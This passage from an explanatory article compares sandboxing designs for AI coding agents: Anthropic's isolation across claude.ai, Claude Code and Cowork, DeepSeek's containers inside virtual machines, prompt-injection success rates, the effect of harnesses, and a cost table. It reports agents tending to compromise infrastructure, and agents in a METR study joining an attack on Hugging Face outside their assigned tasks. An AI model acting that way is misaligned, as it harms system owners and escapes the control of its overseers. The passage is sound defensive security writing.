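A company can reasonably choose different boundaries for the same model, as Anthropic does across its products. On claude.ai, the chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the files disappear after the session. The code never runs on the user's computer, so the main danger is that it could reach another customer or Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic says most of its work before launch therefore went into ordinary server security, such as network settings and logins between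 internal services. Claude has no lasting workspace in this design and can't open the user's own files, which limits what it can do.

Claude Code needs those files, along with the developer's compilers and other tools. It also runs many short commands, and operating-system rules add almost no delay to them. Anthropic expected that developers could judge exceptions to the rules.

Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine because many of its users couldn't tell whether a command would delete their files, and Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their approval. The user chooses which folder to share and can make it read-only, fully writable, or writable with deletion blocked. Blocking deletion is a simple protection against a faulty cleanup script, although code could still overwrite a file's contents.

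Anthropic says it matches isolation to the user's ability to supervise the agent. This explains why Cowork has a stronger boundary than Claude Code, but it relies too heavily on developers' supervision. Their laptops often hold more valuable credentials than an office worker's, and Anthropic's own phishing exercise fooled an employee. The better reason for Claude Code's lighter sandbox is that developers need their real tools. A developer whose project works in a virtual machine should use one.

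The use of gVisor on claude.ai and the advice to give each paying customer a microVM are both defensible, although they also seem to conflict. Anthropic's containers hold little of value and run on isolated servers, and Anthropic has a large security team. A company hosting coding agents would have customers' private repositories in the sandbox, and those customers would be more likely to need Docker or build tools that gVisor handles badly.

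### The case for lighter isolation

Many developers prefer a light sandbox, and speed is one good reason. *Sandlock* points out that the time needed to set up a container or microVM can be disproportionate for a Python script that takes 50 milliseconds. Setup time matters for an agent that needs a fresh sandbox for each of thousands of short scripts, but hardly matters for one that keeps the same sandbox for a whole task.

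Access to real tools, such as a phone plugged into the laptop or a licensed compiler, is harder to replace. Even then, it is safer to run most of the task in the sandbox and let a person start the one step that needs the tool.

DeepSeek uses containers for most software-engineering tasks because they start quickly and many fit on a server. It keeps microVMs for security tests and other work that needs stronger separation. But it runs the containers inside full virtual machines, so code that escapes from a container still isn't on the physical host. One agent crashed a kernel by searching every file from the root folder, which triggered a kernel bug. When containers share a kernel, an unintentional crash like that stops all of them.

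Safeguards in the model and the harness have become much better, and a strong boundary may seem unnecessary if an agent almost never misbehaves. Anthropic reports that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with its production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a task) instead of the short, generic prompts it uses in research. OpenAI's report doesn't give the underlying rates, and it attributes the result to ChatGPT's harness in one place and to Codex's in another.

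A lower rate of harmful runs makes losses less frequent, but each loss can be just as large. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the company's runs does harm, or ten a day. Making harmful runs a hundred times rarer leaves one every ten days, about 37 a year. If each can use a deploy key and causes the $500,000 loss in the earlier example, the company still loses more than $18 million a year. Removing the key cuts the loss from each harmful run to about $500, whatever the model does.

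The hundredfold figure also covers only actions that the model chooses. A malicious package runs its own code, which the system prompt doesn't affect. Attackers can also keep trying, and Anthropic reports that the success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 rose to about 5 or 6% when an attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt each one.

Failures can also spread between agents. METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after reading what others had posted, even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. A failure rate measured on agents working alone could be far too low for agents that can influence one another.

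Light isolation suits the same low-value, single-owner work as a hardened container. Good safeguards in the model and harness don't justify putting a production credential back inside the isolated environment.

### Sandboxes, developer machines and CI runners

| | Disposable sandbox | Developer machine | CI runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use for code nobody has read | Yes, as the default | Only inside a sandbox on the machine | Only in a fresh job without valuable secrets |
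| Who can get code to run | The operator's users, and anyone whose text or packages the agent uses | The developer, and anyone whose text or packages the agent uses | Often anyone who can open an issue or a pull request |
| Largest likely loss | The project's data, and whatever the operator has passed in | Every account the developer is logged in to | A malicious release that reaches every customer |
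| How damage gets out | Allowed services, shared mirrors and the finished patch | Copied credentials, and files that trusted programs run later | Caches, built packages and deployments |
| Access to real tools | Only what the operator installs | Everything the developer has | Whatever the build needs |
| Main cost | About one cent for a ten-minute run, plus set-up time | No extra fee, but the most credentials to protect | Extra jobs, and a person's time for review |
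| First thing to fix | Credentials inside, and the mirror's own internet access | Logins that the agent can read | Any job that runs an agent and can also deploy |
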